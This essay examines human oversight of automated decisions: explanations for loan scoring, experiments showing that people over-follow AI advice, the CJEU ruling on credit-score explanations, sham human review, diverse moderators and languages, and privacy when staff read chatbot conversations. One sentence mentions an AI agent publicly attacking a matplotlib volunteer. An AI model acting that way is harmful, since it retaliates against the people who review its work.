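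A feature-weight explanation shows how much each fact about the translator raised or lowered the result. In a common method based on Shapley values from game theory, the weights add up to the difference between her result and the average. If the software puts the average applicant's risk of default at 10 per cent and hers at 30, the 20-point difference might consist of 12 points for low income, 11 for a short credit history and minus 3 for never missing a payment. The officer can then check the income figure and may find that it comes from a year when she was ill. The weights don't show whether a fact should have affected the estimate, so the officer still has to judge that.

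An example-based explanation shows similar earlier applicants. If the three closest all had salaried jobs and the current applicant does not, the officer has a reason to doubt the comparison. If the screen shows that two of the three failed to repay, that is some evidence about the risk. If it shows only that the software also recommended refusing them, the software may have made the same mistake each time.

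A statement of known limits might include a warning that the software is unreliable for people with irregular incomes. The officer can read it before seeing any recommendation and knows at once that it applies to the translator. But someone must first have tested the software on such people, and the statement cannot cover undiscovered faults.

### A flag without a reason

The Dutch tax authority used software to score childcare benefit applications for risk, and officials checked the files with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no information about why a file had scored highly. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and made many of them repay large sums, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

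Withholding the reasons for a flag can produce an independent second opinion only if the reviewer also doesn't know that the software flagged the file. These officials knew that their files had high scores, but not why. Feature weights might have shown them that nationality counted against people. They would still have needed the authority to object, and an explanation of the score would not have changed the harsh practice of reclaiming a family's whole benefit over small errors.

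### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

In recent experiments, explanations have mostly made people follow AI advice more often, whether or not it was right. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) tested four kinds of explanation for AI recommendations on loan applications. Its 288 online participants, most with little experience of lending, each judged eight applications after eight practice ones. Some had no AI. Others saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence and its overall accuracy, and some of these also saw one kind of explanation: similar cases, feature weights, a rule, or counterfactuals, which are changes to the application that would have reversed the recommendation.

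No type of explanation improved participants' accuracy by the standard Cau and Spano had set in advance, though feature weights and counterfactuals came close. The AI's confidence score had a much clearer effect on behaviour. The odds that a participant followed the AI were about 3.4 times as high when the score was high as when it was low. Yet the AI was right in only two of the four high-confidence cases, and in three of the four low-confidence ones. Cau and Spano had picked the cases to include many errors, so this is weak evidence about confidence scores in general, but it does show that people will follow a badly calibrated one. Participants also read that the AI was 83 per cent accurate, which was true on its test data, but it was right in only five of the eight cases they judged.

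Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured separately how people treated correct and incorrect advice from an AI. They asked 240 people whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. The AI gave its verdict on the cars and was right about 75 per cent of them. Some participants also saw a written explanation, and some also saw the verdicts the AI reached from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone.

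| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points, but only because people agreed with the AI more often and the AI was usually right. By the earlier formula, people's sensitivity to errors was about 0.27 without explanations and 0.35 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even the best-performing group judged only 66.9 per cent of the cars correctly, fewer than if they had accepted every verdict from the AI.

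If people kept behaving as they did here, showing them the separate verdicts would reduce accuracy with a worse AI, one that was right less than about 55 per cent of the time. People were swayed when the two verdicts agreed, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement was no sign of a correct answer. When the verdicts conflicted, people decided much as they would have without seeing them, although the conflict could have been a reason to look more closely.

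Better-written explanations don't solve the problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a set amount. A language model supplied a prediction, alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People agreed with the AI most often when they had a neutral explanation, and much of the increase in agreement came from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations mainly slowed people down.

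An explanation aimed at a specific fault may not make people more sceptical either. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a parole experiment in which 48 participants agreed with the AI in 58.9 per cent of decisions without fairness explanations and 56.6 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. For fairness, though, which advice they rejected matters more than how often they agreed.

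### Explanations that are cheap to check

Explanations can still help if they make it easier to check whether the advice is right. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes a Stanford University analysis that found explanations help in this way only when using them takes less effort than doing the task unaided and the person has a reason to make that effort.

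The first condition matters because it affects how long the loan officer needs to find an error. Suppose one recommendation in 20 is wrong because of an incorrect income figure, and checking a whole application takes 20 minutes. The officer would spend an average of 400 minutes to find each error. If the screen showed the income figure the software used next to the translator's latest tax return, each check might take one minute, and finding an error would take an average of 20 minutes. A paragraph on why low income predicts default would take nearly a minute to read and would not reveal the error.

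Experiments with language models support the distinction. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas links to sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. A review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), concludes that cues that make an answer easier to check work differently from cues that make it look more authoritative.

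A link can be both, because people may trust an answer for having sources without opening them. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, note that participants in earlier research opened a source only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. In their own experiment, 208 people decided whether to accept an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, and could open the evidence in the same window. They named the evidence as their most useful source of information, regardless of the kind of explanation they had or whether the AI was right. But they used the evidence less when they also had a written explanation. A bank that adds a fluent summary to the translator's file could therefore make the officer less likely to open her tax return.

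The experiments may understate what a motivated overseer can do. Mishra and colleagues paid participants a fixed £2.50 however well they judged the cars, and Cau and Spano added only 12p for each correct loan decision. A loan officer who has to answer for mistakes has more reason to check than these participants did, though one with a daily quota may have less. Spatola argues that time pressure and productivity targets make it rational to defer to the software.

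### Reasons a person can contest

The translator can use an explanation differently from the loan officer, because she knows things about her life that are not in the file. The reason "insufficient creditworthiness" gives her nothing to dispute, but if the bank tells her that it used an income of €1,400 a month, she can see straight away that the figure comes from the year she was ill.

To contest the decision, she needs to know which information about her the bank used and how it affected the decision. She can then correct anything false, argue that something true should not count, or point out something the bank left out. It also helps to know who can change the decision and the deadline for objecting. Giving reasons can show respect even when there is nothing to correct, but a polite letter without this information would not help her challenge a mistake.

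A counterfactual, such as "you would have got the loan with €300 more a month", shows the translator that income mattered and how close she came to approval. It can also mislead, because several changes might have reversed the result. A bank could truthfully mention her income and leave out that she would also have got the loan with a different nationality. She would then try to earn more when she should be complaining about discrimination.

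### A ten-euro phone contract

In a case about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract, the EU's Court of Justice considered what a company has to explain about an automated assessment. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer the contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing too low. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and supplied a score that suggested her credit was very good, which seemed to contradict the refusal.

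An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency owed her more information, but she did not get it. A second court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive her data, the formula, the values the agency had assigned to her, and a list of other scores calculated in the same way so that she could check her own. That court then asked the Court of Justice what EU data protection law required.

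According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the February 2025 ruling, a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. The court suggested that it might be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual and has the weakness just described, but the duty to explain how the company used the data requires more than that.

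The word "actually" matters because a clear explanation is useless if it describes a calculation other than the one used. The court held that the agency would have to explain any difference between the score it had sent the customer and the score that led to the refusal. She could also use her right of access to obtain the assessment actually used.

The agency had argued that it could withhold further details because they were trade secrets. The concern is reasonable, since a competitor could copy a scoring formula and applicants could game it. But a company that decided for itself what was secret could also hide its mistakes. The court therefore required companies to show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. It also ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied people access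 when a trade secret was at stake.

With this arrangement, someone independent can check the formula even if the customer never sees it. But more than five years passed between the first Austrian ruling and the answer from the Court of Justice. Few people would pursue a €10 contract for that long, so most will depend on the explanation the company gives them at the start.

### People for show and people behind the screen

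The translator might also want to know whether anyone at the bank considered her application. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, distinguish between a human being in the loop and only appearing to be. They count a person as "in the loop" only if that person has a meaningful influence on the particular case, so being present is not enough.

| | A person influences the case | Nobody influences the case |
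|---|---|---|
| **It looks human** | "Manifest humanity": a doctor uses a scan to make a diagnosis | "Skeuomorphic humanity": a clerk announces a result but has no power to change it |
| **It looks automated** | "Faux automation": hidden workers type up receipts for an app | "Full automation": a machine draws lottery numbers |

A skeuomorph is a feature that imitates an older design, like the shutter click on a phone camera. The clerk has a similar effect if customers see a person and assume that someone is exercising judgement. Google's Duplex, which phoned businesses to make bookings, misled people about both machine and human involvement. In early demonstrations, it sounded human and did not disclose that it was a machine. Google later said that people started about 25 per cent of the calls and stepped in on about 15 per cent of the automated ones.

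A false appearance of human review can make mistakes harder to correct, even when it does not change the initial decisions. Suppose two banks use identical software and refuse the same people. One admits that the refusals are automatic, while the other has a loan officer sign them, although the officer cannot change anything. The second bank's customers may waste their one appeal on the officer, or fail to ask for a human review because they think they have already had one.

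Even if neither bank ever changed a decision, the second would still be deceiving its customers. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues add that this harms the public, because citizens cannot decide whether they accept automated lending if they believe people are doing it. But they don't think a human appearance is always wrong. A care robot with a human manner might comfort an elderly patient. This seems easier to defend than the signed refusal, because the patient is not relying on the robot to hear an appeal.

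Human work that looks automated raises different problems. Users of Expensify, an app for expense claims, thought that software was reading their receipts, but the company was sending some to online workers. Even when a worker typed a receipt exactly as software would have, a stranger had seen where the customer had been and what they had bought. Hiding the work also makes it easier to hide poor pay and conditions.

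People may also complain about the wrong problem if they don't know who makes a decision. For example, if users of a social network think an algorithm removes posts, but human moderators make many of the decisions, they may demand more human review when the moderators need better rules or training. People also can't ask whether a reviewer is competent or biased if they don't know the reviewer exists.

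Brennan-Marquez and colleagues struggle to think of cases where faux automation would be ideal. They suggest a comparison with firing squads, where nobody knows who fired the fatal shot. Reviewers may similarly need protection from reprisals, such as an AI agent's public attack on a matplotlib volunteer. But an organisation can keep a reviewer's name secret without pretending that a computer made the decision.

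Many real cases fall between the table's categories. According to the EDPS, police officers in Durham, England, had the final say on what happened to suspects but often followed software that rated the risk of reoffending. Saying that an officer decided would have been true but misleading. The translator's bank could avoid misleading her by telling her whether the loan officer read her tax return, whether they did so before the refusal, and whether they could have approved the loan.

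## Inclusiveness in who oversees and who is heard

Inclusiveness in oversight involves two questions. The first is whether the people who oversee a system can recognise harm to people unlike themselves, because reviewers cannot correct a harm they don't recognise. The second is whether affected people can take part in decisions about the system and complain about its results, since a clear explanation is of little use to someone who has no workable way to complain.

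A system can do badly on both and still pass a test of parity between groups. Suppose an employer's software transcribes recorded interview answers and scores the text. *Lost in Transcription* (2024) found that speech recognition makes more mistakes with people who stammer, so the software may be scoring garbled sentences. Of 1,000 applicants, 100 are disabled, and ten of those stammer. The software selects none of the ten but 20 per cent of everyone else. It therefore selects 18 of the 100 disabled applicants. Their selection rate is 90 per cent of the rate for other applicants, well above the 80 per cent threshold in US employment guidelines. Even a separate check on the ten would be inconclusive, because if each had a 20 per cent chance of selection, all ten would still be rejected about one time in nine.

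Anyone who compared a recording with its transcript could find the fault in minutes, but they would have to think to look. Listening to the recording alone might not be enough. *Cripping AI* (2026), a paper on disabled people's experience of AI, notes that some people who stammer sound fluent because they replace every word they get stuck on. A recruiter who didn't know this might hear a roundabout answer and think the applicant was vague.

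In its *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) accuses the software company Intuit and the video interview provider HireVue of discriminating against D.K., an Intuit employee seeking promotion. D.K. is a Deaf Indigenous woman who speaks with a deaf accent. According to a summary by the law firm Proskauer, the complaint says that parts of HireVue's platform had no subtitles and that D.K. asked for captions written by a person but did not get them. After the interview, she received automated feedback advising her to practise active listening. If these allegations are true, she asked for help before the interview and did not get it, and nobody who handled the results afterwards recognised what had gone wrong.

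### Why a uniform team might miss harm

The argument for varied overseers is that people notice many harms because they know a particular situation, such as how people hide a stammer or which words are slurs in a particular town. People pick up much of this knowledge by living in the situation, so it is unevenly spread. A team whose members have led similar lives will therefore miss some harms, even if none of them prefers people like themselves. The underlying idea, which philosophers call standpoint epistemology, is that what people know depends partly on their social position, and that marginalised people are better placed to learn some things.

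Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made a mistake of this kind during the fighting in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. The consultancy BSR, which Meta asked to review its conduct, found that an outsourced Meta worker had copied terms from a US Treasury list into a list of blocked hashtags. The Treasury list included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. As a result, searches no longer showed posts tagged #AlAqsa, which many people were using to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

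A Palestinian colleague would probably have caught the error, but so would anyone else who knew about the mosque. The argument therefore holds only if the team has not acquired the missing knowledge in some other way, such as through training or by asking people. Varied recruitment is most useful where the knowledge is hard to write down, or where the team doesn't know what to ask. It doesn't help if colleagues ignore what the new member notices.

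### How much a rater's background matters

Researchers can test whether this knowledge is unevenly spread by asking people from different backgrounds to judge the same material. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, had 828 people in the United States rate machine-written posts about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women. Half the ratings of each post came from members of the group it was about. Members and non-members reached different verdicts on 27.5 per cent of the posts. Any two panels would have differed on some posts, because each side had only about three raters per post and raters often disagreed. But the differences in ratings were too large to be due to chance alone.

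People outside a group more often saw harm where members saw none than the other way round, especially in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. Posts about Asian people were the clear exception. A uniform team of moderators might therefore miss some attacks on a group and also silence its members by deleting harmless posts, such as those that reclaim an insult.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, measured how much individuals differ. They asked 637 people, spread evenly across ages, genders and five ethnic groups, to rate 1,000 AI-generated images, most of which had divided earlier raters. A Black rater had a 57 per cent chance of seeing more harm than a white rater, and a woman had a 55 per cent chance of seeing more harm than a man, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. When raters judged how harmful other people would find the images, these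 figures fell to 53 and 52 per cent. Overseers mostly have to judge harm to others, so their backgrounds may matter less than the differences in personal reactions suggest.

Small differences between individuals can still change a team's decisions. In simulations with panels of five, panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 images that concerned bias (about 5 or 6 per cent) when panels drawn from everyone else passed them. Raters trained in safety policy also missed many of the biased images that the varied group flagged. Rastogi and colleagues did not know the trained raters' backgrounds, so they could not tell whether the training or the backgrounds explained the difference.

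### One member cannot speak for a group

Adding one person from each group would not be enough. In these figures, a Black rater sees more harm than a white rater only 57 per cent of the time, so one person's verdict is a poor guide to what the group thinks.

In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfémi Táíwò accepts the basic idea of standpoint epistemology but objects to the habit of deferring to whichever member of a group is present, because people who reach influential positions have often had advantages that most of their group lack. Táíwò, a Black professor whose parents immigrated as skilled workers, describes a journalist who offered him a story about a poor neighbourhood because she didn't know what it was like to be Black. He hadn't grown up in that kind of neighbourhood either. Similarly, a company that hires a Deaf graduate to oversee its interview software may learn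 little about the problems of Deaf applicants who left school at sixteen.

Táíwò would rather see institutions gather information with the people affected. His example is Flint, Michigan, which changed its water source in 2014. Within a month, residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and smelled. The state's environment agency, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted the water was safe. The emergency manager in charge of the change was Black, like many of the residents, but that did not protect them. The residents handed out sample kits and worked with scientists whose laboratories could show that the official lead figures were wrong.

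An employer could do something similar by asking several people who stammer to try its interview software, then comparing the transcripts with the recordings. The participants would know where to look for problems, and the comparison would show how often the software failed, so no one would have to speak for everyone who stammers.

### When nobody reads the language

Reviewers cannot recognise the harm in a post they cannot read. *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (Reuters, 2018) reports that in early 2015 Facebook had two Burmese speakers reviewing posts from Myanmar, where it had 7.3 million active users that year. Users could write in Burmese, but the system for reporting posts was in English. Facebook's tool translated a call to kill every Muslim in the country as "I shouldn’t have a rainbow in Myanmar."

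By June 2018, a Facebook contractor had about 60 people reviewing Burmese content. Two months later, Reuters still found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images on Facebook attacking the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, or other Muslims. By then, about 700,000 Rohingya had fled a military crackdown, and a United Nations investigator had said that people used Facebook to incite violence against them. Facebook admitted that it had been too slow to respond to warnings.

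Meta could moderate content in only four of the 85 languages spoken in Ethiopia, according to Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023). During the war in northern Ethiopia, Facebook users posted the name, photograph and workplace of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan professor, and accused him of links to a rebel party. His son reported the posts repeatedly. Attackers killed Amare outside his home in November 2021. Meta disagreed with Amnesty International's findings. The missing languages may not explain this death, since reports can also fail because a company has too few staff or the wrong priorities. But Meta had rated its own capacity to deal with violent content in Ethiopia at zero out of three.

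A reviewer who speaks the language of a post may still misjudge it if they don't know the dialect. BSR found that in May 2021 Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per speaker. One possible cause was that posts went to reviewers who did not understand Palestinian Arabic. Meta was more likely to miss harmful posts in Hebrew, largely because it had no software to detect hostile speech in that language and had just lost Hebrew-speaking moderators. Three years later, Meta was still working on sending posts to reviewers who know the dialect (Meta, 2024).

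EU law now makes large platforms publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* used reports from 2023 and 2024 to estimate that about 16 million X users in the EU had no moderator for their national language. For the same volume of posts, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had on average 7.5 per cent as many moderators as English on X, and 55 per cent as many on YouTube.

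Having more moderators for a language does not guarantee its speakers better protection. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) examined 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. Five months later, 80 per cent of the hateful ones were still online, with no clear difference between languages. The researchers then simulated a system in which software ranked the tweets and moderators checked the worst first. With the staff Twitter (now X) reported, this would have noticeably reduced people's exposure to hate in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. Twitter therefore had enough moderators to protect English speakers better than it did, but too few to do much for Arabic speakers even if it had used them well.

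### Giving affected people a say

People affected by an AI system can supply knowledge that its overseers lack, whoever the overseers are. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) asks governments to let different groups participate throughout an AI system's life, and treats inclusive public oversight as part of human oversight. The recommendation is not binding and does not specify how much influence participants should have.

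People affected by a system can first be heard while developers are building it. *Cripping AI* describes the work of AImpower.org, a non-profit that involves people who stammer in collecting speech recordings and governing their use. The non-profit has used such recordings to test speech recognition and adapt it to stammering. This could prevent errors that an overseer would otherwise have to catch, but it helps job applicants only if makers of interview software adopt the improvements.

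Amsterdam consulted a panel of up to 15 ordinary citizens and interest-group members about Slimme Check, software that helped officials decide which welfare applications to investigate. In March 2022 the panel advised the city to stop, according to openresearch.amsterdam. It objected that treating a person's age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory, and that the city was using too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. The developers removed variables that might discriminate, and the city went ahead with a pilot in 2023 despite the advice. The software seemed to work better than the old method, but the evaluation could not establish whether it discriminated, and the responsible alderman ended the project that November.

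The panel had reached the same conclusion 20 months earlier. Its advice improved the software but could not stop the pilot. An outside expert also recommended ending the project, so it is unclear how much the panel influenced the final decision. The city has since discontinued the panel.

Worker representatives in France have more leverage. In companies with at least 50 employees, management must consult the works council before introducing new technology. The council's opinion is advisory, but courts can make the company wait for it. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended several AI tools that a company had described as a pilot, as National Law Review's *Deployment of AI in the Workplace in France* (2025) reports. The Paris Court of Appeal issued a similar order in May 2026, according to the law firm Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies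 into the company* (2026).

The duty has limits. In February 2026 another Paris court decided that introducing Microsoft's Copilot 365 assistant was not a big enough change to require consultation, according to CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important*. Works councils also represent a company's employees, so consulting them is a poor substitute for hearing from the applicants its hiring software rejects.

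### Appeals that people can use

Consultation cannot reveal every mistake in advance, so people also need a way to challenge decisions about them. When Meta wrongly removed posts in May 2021, it also recorded strikes against the users' accounts, which could make their later posts less visible. It cancelled the strikes of users who appealed successfully, but those who had not appealed kept theirs, including anyone who could not manage the appeal process.

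Small details of the reporting process can defeat even determined people. In Myanmar, activists reported a photograph of an aid worker whom a post called a traitor, and Facebook replied that it broke no rules. The activists complained for six weeks before an employee explained that they had reported only the photograph, not the comment above it.

An appeal should not depend on the technology that caused the problem. Someone whose stammer confused the interview software should not have to complain to an automated phone line. A Deaf applicant may need an interpreter and extra time to arrange one. A welfare claimant without internet access may need a paper form, an office to visit or permission for a relative to act for them.

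Inaccessible appeals also mislead overseers who use them to find faults. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 100 people who find the online appeal form easy to use and 100 who struggle with it. If 40 of the first group and 10 of the second appeal, and all succeed, the organisation's records will show four times as many errors in the first group. Its overseers may then look for the fault in the wrong place. To find the other 150 errors, they would have to check refusals that nobody had appealed against.

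## Privacy when oversight means reading personal data

Reviewers who check refusals that nobody has appealed must open the files of people who never asked for a review. Reviews also affect the privacy of people who do ask. European data protection law lets someone who has received a solely automated decision request a review by a person. The translator whose bank refused her a loan may be glad of one, but the reviewer will then read her bank statements, and perhaps her account of the year she was ill, which only software had processed until then.

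### A conversation about illness

Privacy can mean control over information about oneself, freedom from being observed, or keeping information in the setting where it belongs. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this last idea contextual integrity. For example, a laboratory can properly send a patient's test results to a doctor, but the doctor can't properly pass them on to the patient's employer.

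Suppose a pregnant woman with epilepsy asks a chatbot whether her medicine is safe. She has agreed in the settings that staff may read her conversations to improve the service, and a contractor reads this one to check the answer. If she understood what she was agreeing to and could have refused, she kept control of her information. But a stranger has still read something she may have told nobody else, even if the contractor doesn't know her name. Whether the information has left its proper context depends on how it is used. Checking the answer serves her purpose of getting reliable medical advice, but passing the conversation to the advertising department would not.

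If software labelled a woman as pregnant and sold the label to an insurer without asking her, no person would have observed her, but she would have lost control of the information and it would have gone to the wrong place. If she had written about her sister's epilepsy, her sister would not have consented to anything. Consent therefore addresses only one of the three concerns (observation, control and where information goes), and only for the person who gives it.

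### What reviewers heard and saw

In July 2019 the Guardian reported that contractors who checked recordings from Siri, Apple's voice assistant, regularly heard private medical details, drug deals and couples having sex. The contractors judged whether Siri had responded properly, a form of systemic oversight. Some recordings had started by accident, when another sound triggered Siri instead of its wake phrase. Apple did not state explicitly in its public privacy documents that people would listen. It said that contractors heard less than 1 per cent of daily requests and did not see the user's Apple ID, though a recording can contain a name or address. Apple suspended the checks and apologised, then resumed them only for users who opted in, with its own employees listening.

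Meta's smart glasses have a camera and let wearers ask an AI assistant about what they see. In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers reported that workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Kenya, had been viewing and labelling footage from the glasses for Meta. The workers described seeing people undress, use the bathroom and have sex, as Hong (2026) recounts in *‘Feeding the beast’*. Fortune (2026) describes a case in which glasses left on a bedside table filmed a partner who had never consented.

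Meta says on its website that it built the glasses "with your privacy in mind". But the assistant automatically processes speech, images and sometimes video to work, according to The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards*. Under Meta's terms, review may be automated or manual, according to Board Stewardship's *Meta Faces UK ICO’s Scrutiny After Reports Of Smart Glasses Content Review*. A wearer could have learned from those terms that a person might look at the footage, but the partner was given no terms. Fox Rothschild's *Do We Have An Expectation Of Privacy In Public?* (2026) notes that owners may be able to opt out of AI training, while the people they film may have no comparable choice.

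Meta says it filters the footage to help remove identifying information, but some workers said they still saw recognisable faces. Biometric Update's *Biometric features in smart glasses could trigger AI Act rules* reports that in December a Dutch consumer organisation published tests challenging Meta's assurance that the glasses obscure bystanders' faces before sending images to its servers.

The UK regulator wrote to Meta about the Swedish report, and Kenya's regulator opened an investigation. A lawsuit filed in California in March now also covers people who did not know wearers were filming them. Meta disputes the allegations, and no court has ruled on them. EU member states support changes to data protection law that could make it easier to train AI on such footage. The proposals include removing people's unconditional right to object (Soares, 2026, *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta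 Use Smart Glasses Footage*).

Checking a decision about someone is a stronger reason to look at their data than improving a product. A reviewer who opens the translator's file might get her the loan, but the partner in the bedroom gained nothing from being seen by someone in Nairobi.

### Whether to call the police

Staff at chatbot companies sometimes read a conversation to protect somebody other than the user. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, from Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, who had described scenarios involving gun violence. The Decoder reports that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the police, but management decided against it. OpenAI said the activity did not meet its threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". It banned the account, but Van Rootselaar opened a second one,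 which OpenAI says it did not know about until after she had killed eight people and herself in February 2026.

According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has told users that people review conversations in which someone seems to be planning to harm others, and that reviewers can report an imminent threat to the police. But OpenAI published this later in the summer of 2025, after its staff had discussed this account.

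OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since apologised to the town. Victims' lawsuits allege that the company's investigators recommended telling the police and that its global affairs team overruled them, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). British Columbia is also suing. Its privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to hand over information, and the company is challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

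This case alone cannot show that the threshold was too high, because OpenAI has not said how many similar accounts belonged to people who harmed nobody. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that its criteria allow for users who never state a target, method or time. It made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) that the company did not say how many led to arrests or how the figure compares with earlier quarters.

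A lower threshold would send the police to more people who were never going to hurt anyone. Fear of being reported could also discourage people from discussing their mental health with a chatbot, a risk raised in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*.

### Opening 10,000 conversations

A company that reviews 1 per cent of a million conversations reads 10,000 of them, which takes 500 hours at three minutes each. If the company picks them at random, a person who has 200 conversations in a year has an 87 per cent chance that a stranger will read at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

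Automated filtering can reduce the number of conversations that reviewers read. If 100 of the million conversations contain a serious threat, reviewers who read a random 1 per cent would read 10,000 conversations and find about one threat. With a filter that flags 90 per cent of the threats and 0.1 per cent of everything else, they would read about 1,090 conversations and find 90 threats.

OpenAI reports that in early internal tests, its new classifier for child sexual abuse material cut the number of images needing review by 48 per cent while finding roughly as many abusive images, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*.

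Many of the 1,000 harmless conversations that the filter flags will probably come from crime writers, people in distress and victims describing what someone did to them. With filtering, strangers therefore read fewer conversations, but the ones they read are among the most private.

Reviewers also don't see the threats that the filter misses. In this example, ten threats remain among almost 999,000 unflagged conversations, and a random sample of 10,000 would have only about a one in ten chance of including any of them. The company could instead test the filter with invented threats, which exposes nobody's data, although real threats may look different.

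### What hiding information costs

Redaction removes details such as names, addresses and faces before a reviewer sees the data. It works well when those details don't affect the judgement. To check the advice about epilepsy, the contractor doesn't need the woman's name or town, but does need to know her medicine, her dose and that she is pregnant, which are the most sensitive facts in the conversation. Redaction can also hinder fairness checks, because an auditor who compares how a system treats men and women has to know each applicant's gender.

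Messages can be misread when the replies to them are left out. In 2026 OpenAI passed information to the FBI about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son, and the FBI alerted Brazil. The farmer spent 54 days in custody. According to Rijo, his lawyer denies that he is guilty and says investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, they could not tell from the messages alone which ideas he had raised himself and which were responses to something the chatbot had written.

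Pseudonyms replace a user's name with a code that stays the same across conversations. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher cited by TechCentral.ie, argues that identifying a credible threat requires looking at patterns across several sessions. A code lets a reviewer do that without knowing the user's name. But the more the reviewer reads, the easier it is to identify the user from details such as a job, a village and an illness. The code also prevents the reviewer from checking facts outside the conversation, such as whether the user lives near a school they mentioned. One solution is for another employee to hold the key that links codes to names, and to reveal a name only if the reviewer recommends calling the police.

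Aggregate summaries suit systemic oversight. Software might report that the chatbot gave a wrong dose in 3 per cent of conversations about epilepsy, without showing staff any of them. The overseer would learn of the problem but not its cause or which users to warn. If only one user had a rare condition, a summary could still identify her. The company could leave out small counts, but then overseers would miss errors that affect only small groups.

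Role-based access gives each worker only the data their task requires. A contractor who checks medical answers might see only one exchange, while a few specialists can open a user's whole history. A sentence in that exchange may alarm the contractor, who can't see that it comes from a short story the user began the day before. If the contractor refers it to a specialist, a second stranger reads the conversation.

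Access logs record who opened which file and when, so they can expose an employee who looks up a neighbour, though only after it has happened. Logs don't limit what reviewers can see, but reviewers who expect questions about every extra file may avoid opening earlier messages they need.

Deleting data limits what later leaks can expose, but it also destroys evidence. On 3 December a US judge ordered Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT logs to be published with narrow redactions, according to HeadTopics' *Judge Orders Release of ChatGPT Logs in Tumbler Ridge Shooting Case*. If OpenAI had deleted the logs when it banned her, the families would find it much harder to establish what its staff had read. A company could delete its review copies of harmless conversations within weeks, and keep its copies of conversations that led to a ban or a police report until the deadline for a legal challenge has passed.

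### Watching the reviewers

An organisation that has to prove its reviewers actually examined the files needs records of which files each reviewer opened, for how long and what they changed. These records are personal data about the reviewer. They can protect affected people by exposing cursory reviews, such as those at Cigna that took 1.2 seconds per claim, but they can also reveal when a reviewer took breaks or worked slowly because of illness.

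Monitoring reviewers more closely can also expose the affected person again. Recording the reviewer's screen would copy the woman's conversation about epilepsy into another system, where managers could watch it. Asking a colleague to repeat some of the reviews has a similar effect. If the company double-checks 5 per cent of its 10,000 conversations, two strangers will have read each of those 500.

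The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, a security screening method that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. A chatbot company could similarly test whether its reviewers notice danger by putting invented conversations into their queue, which would not expose any user's data.

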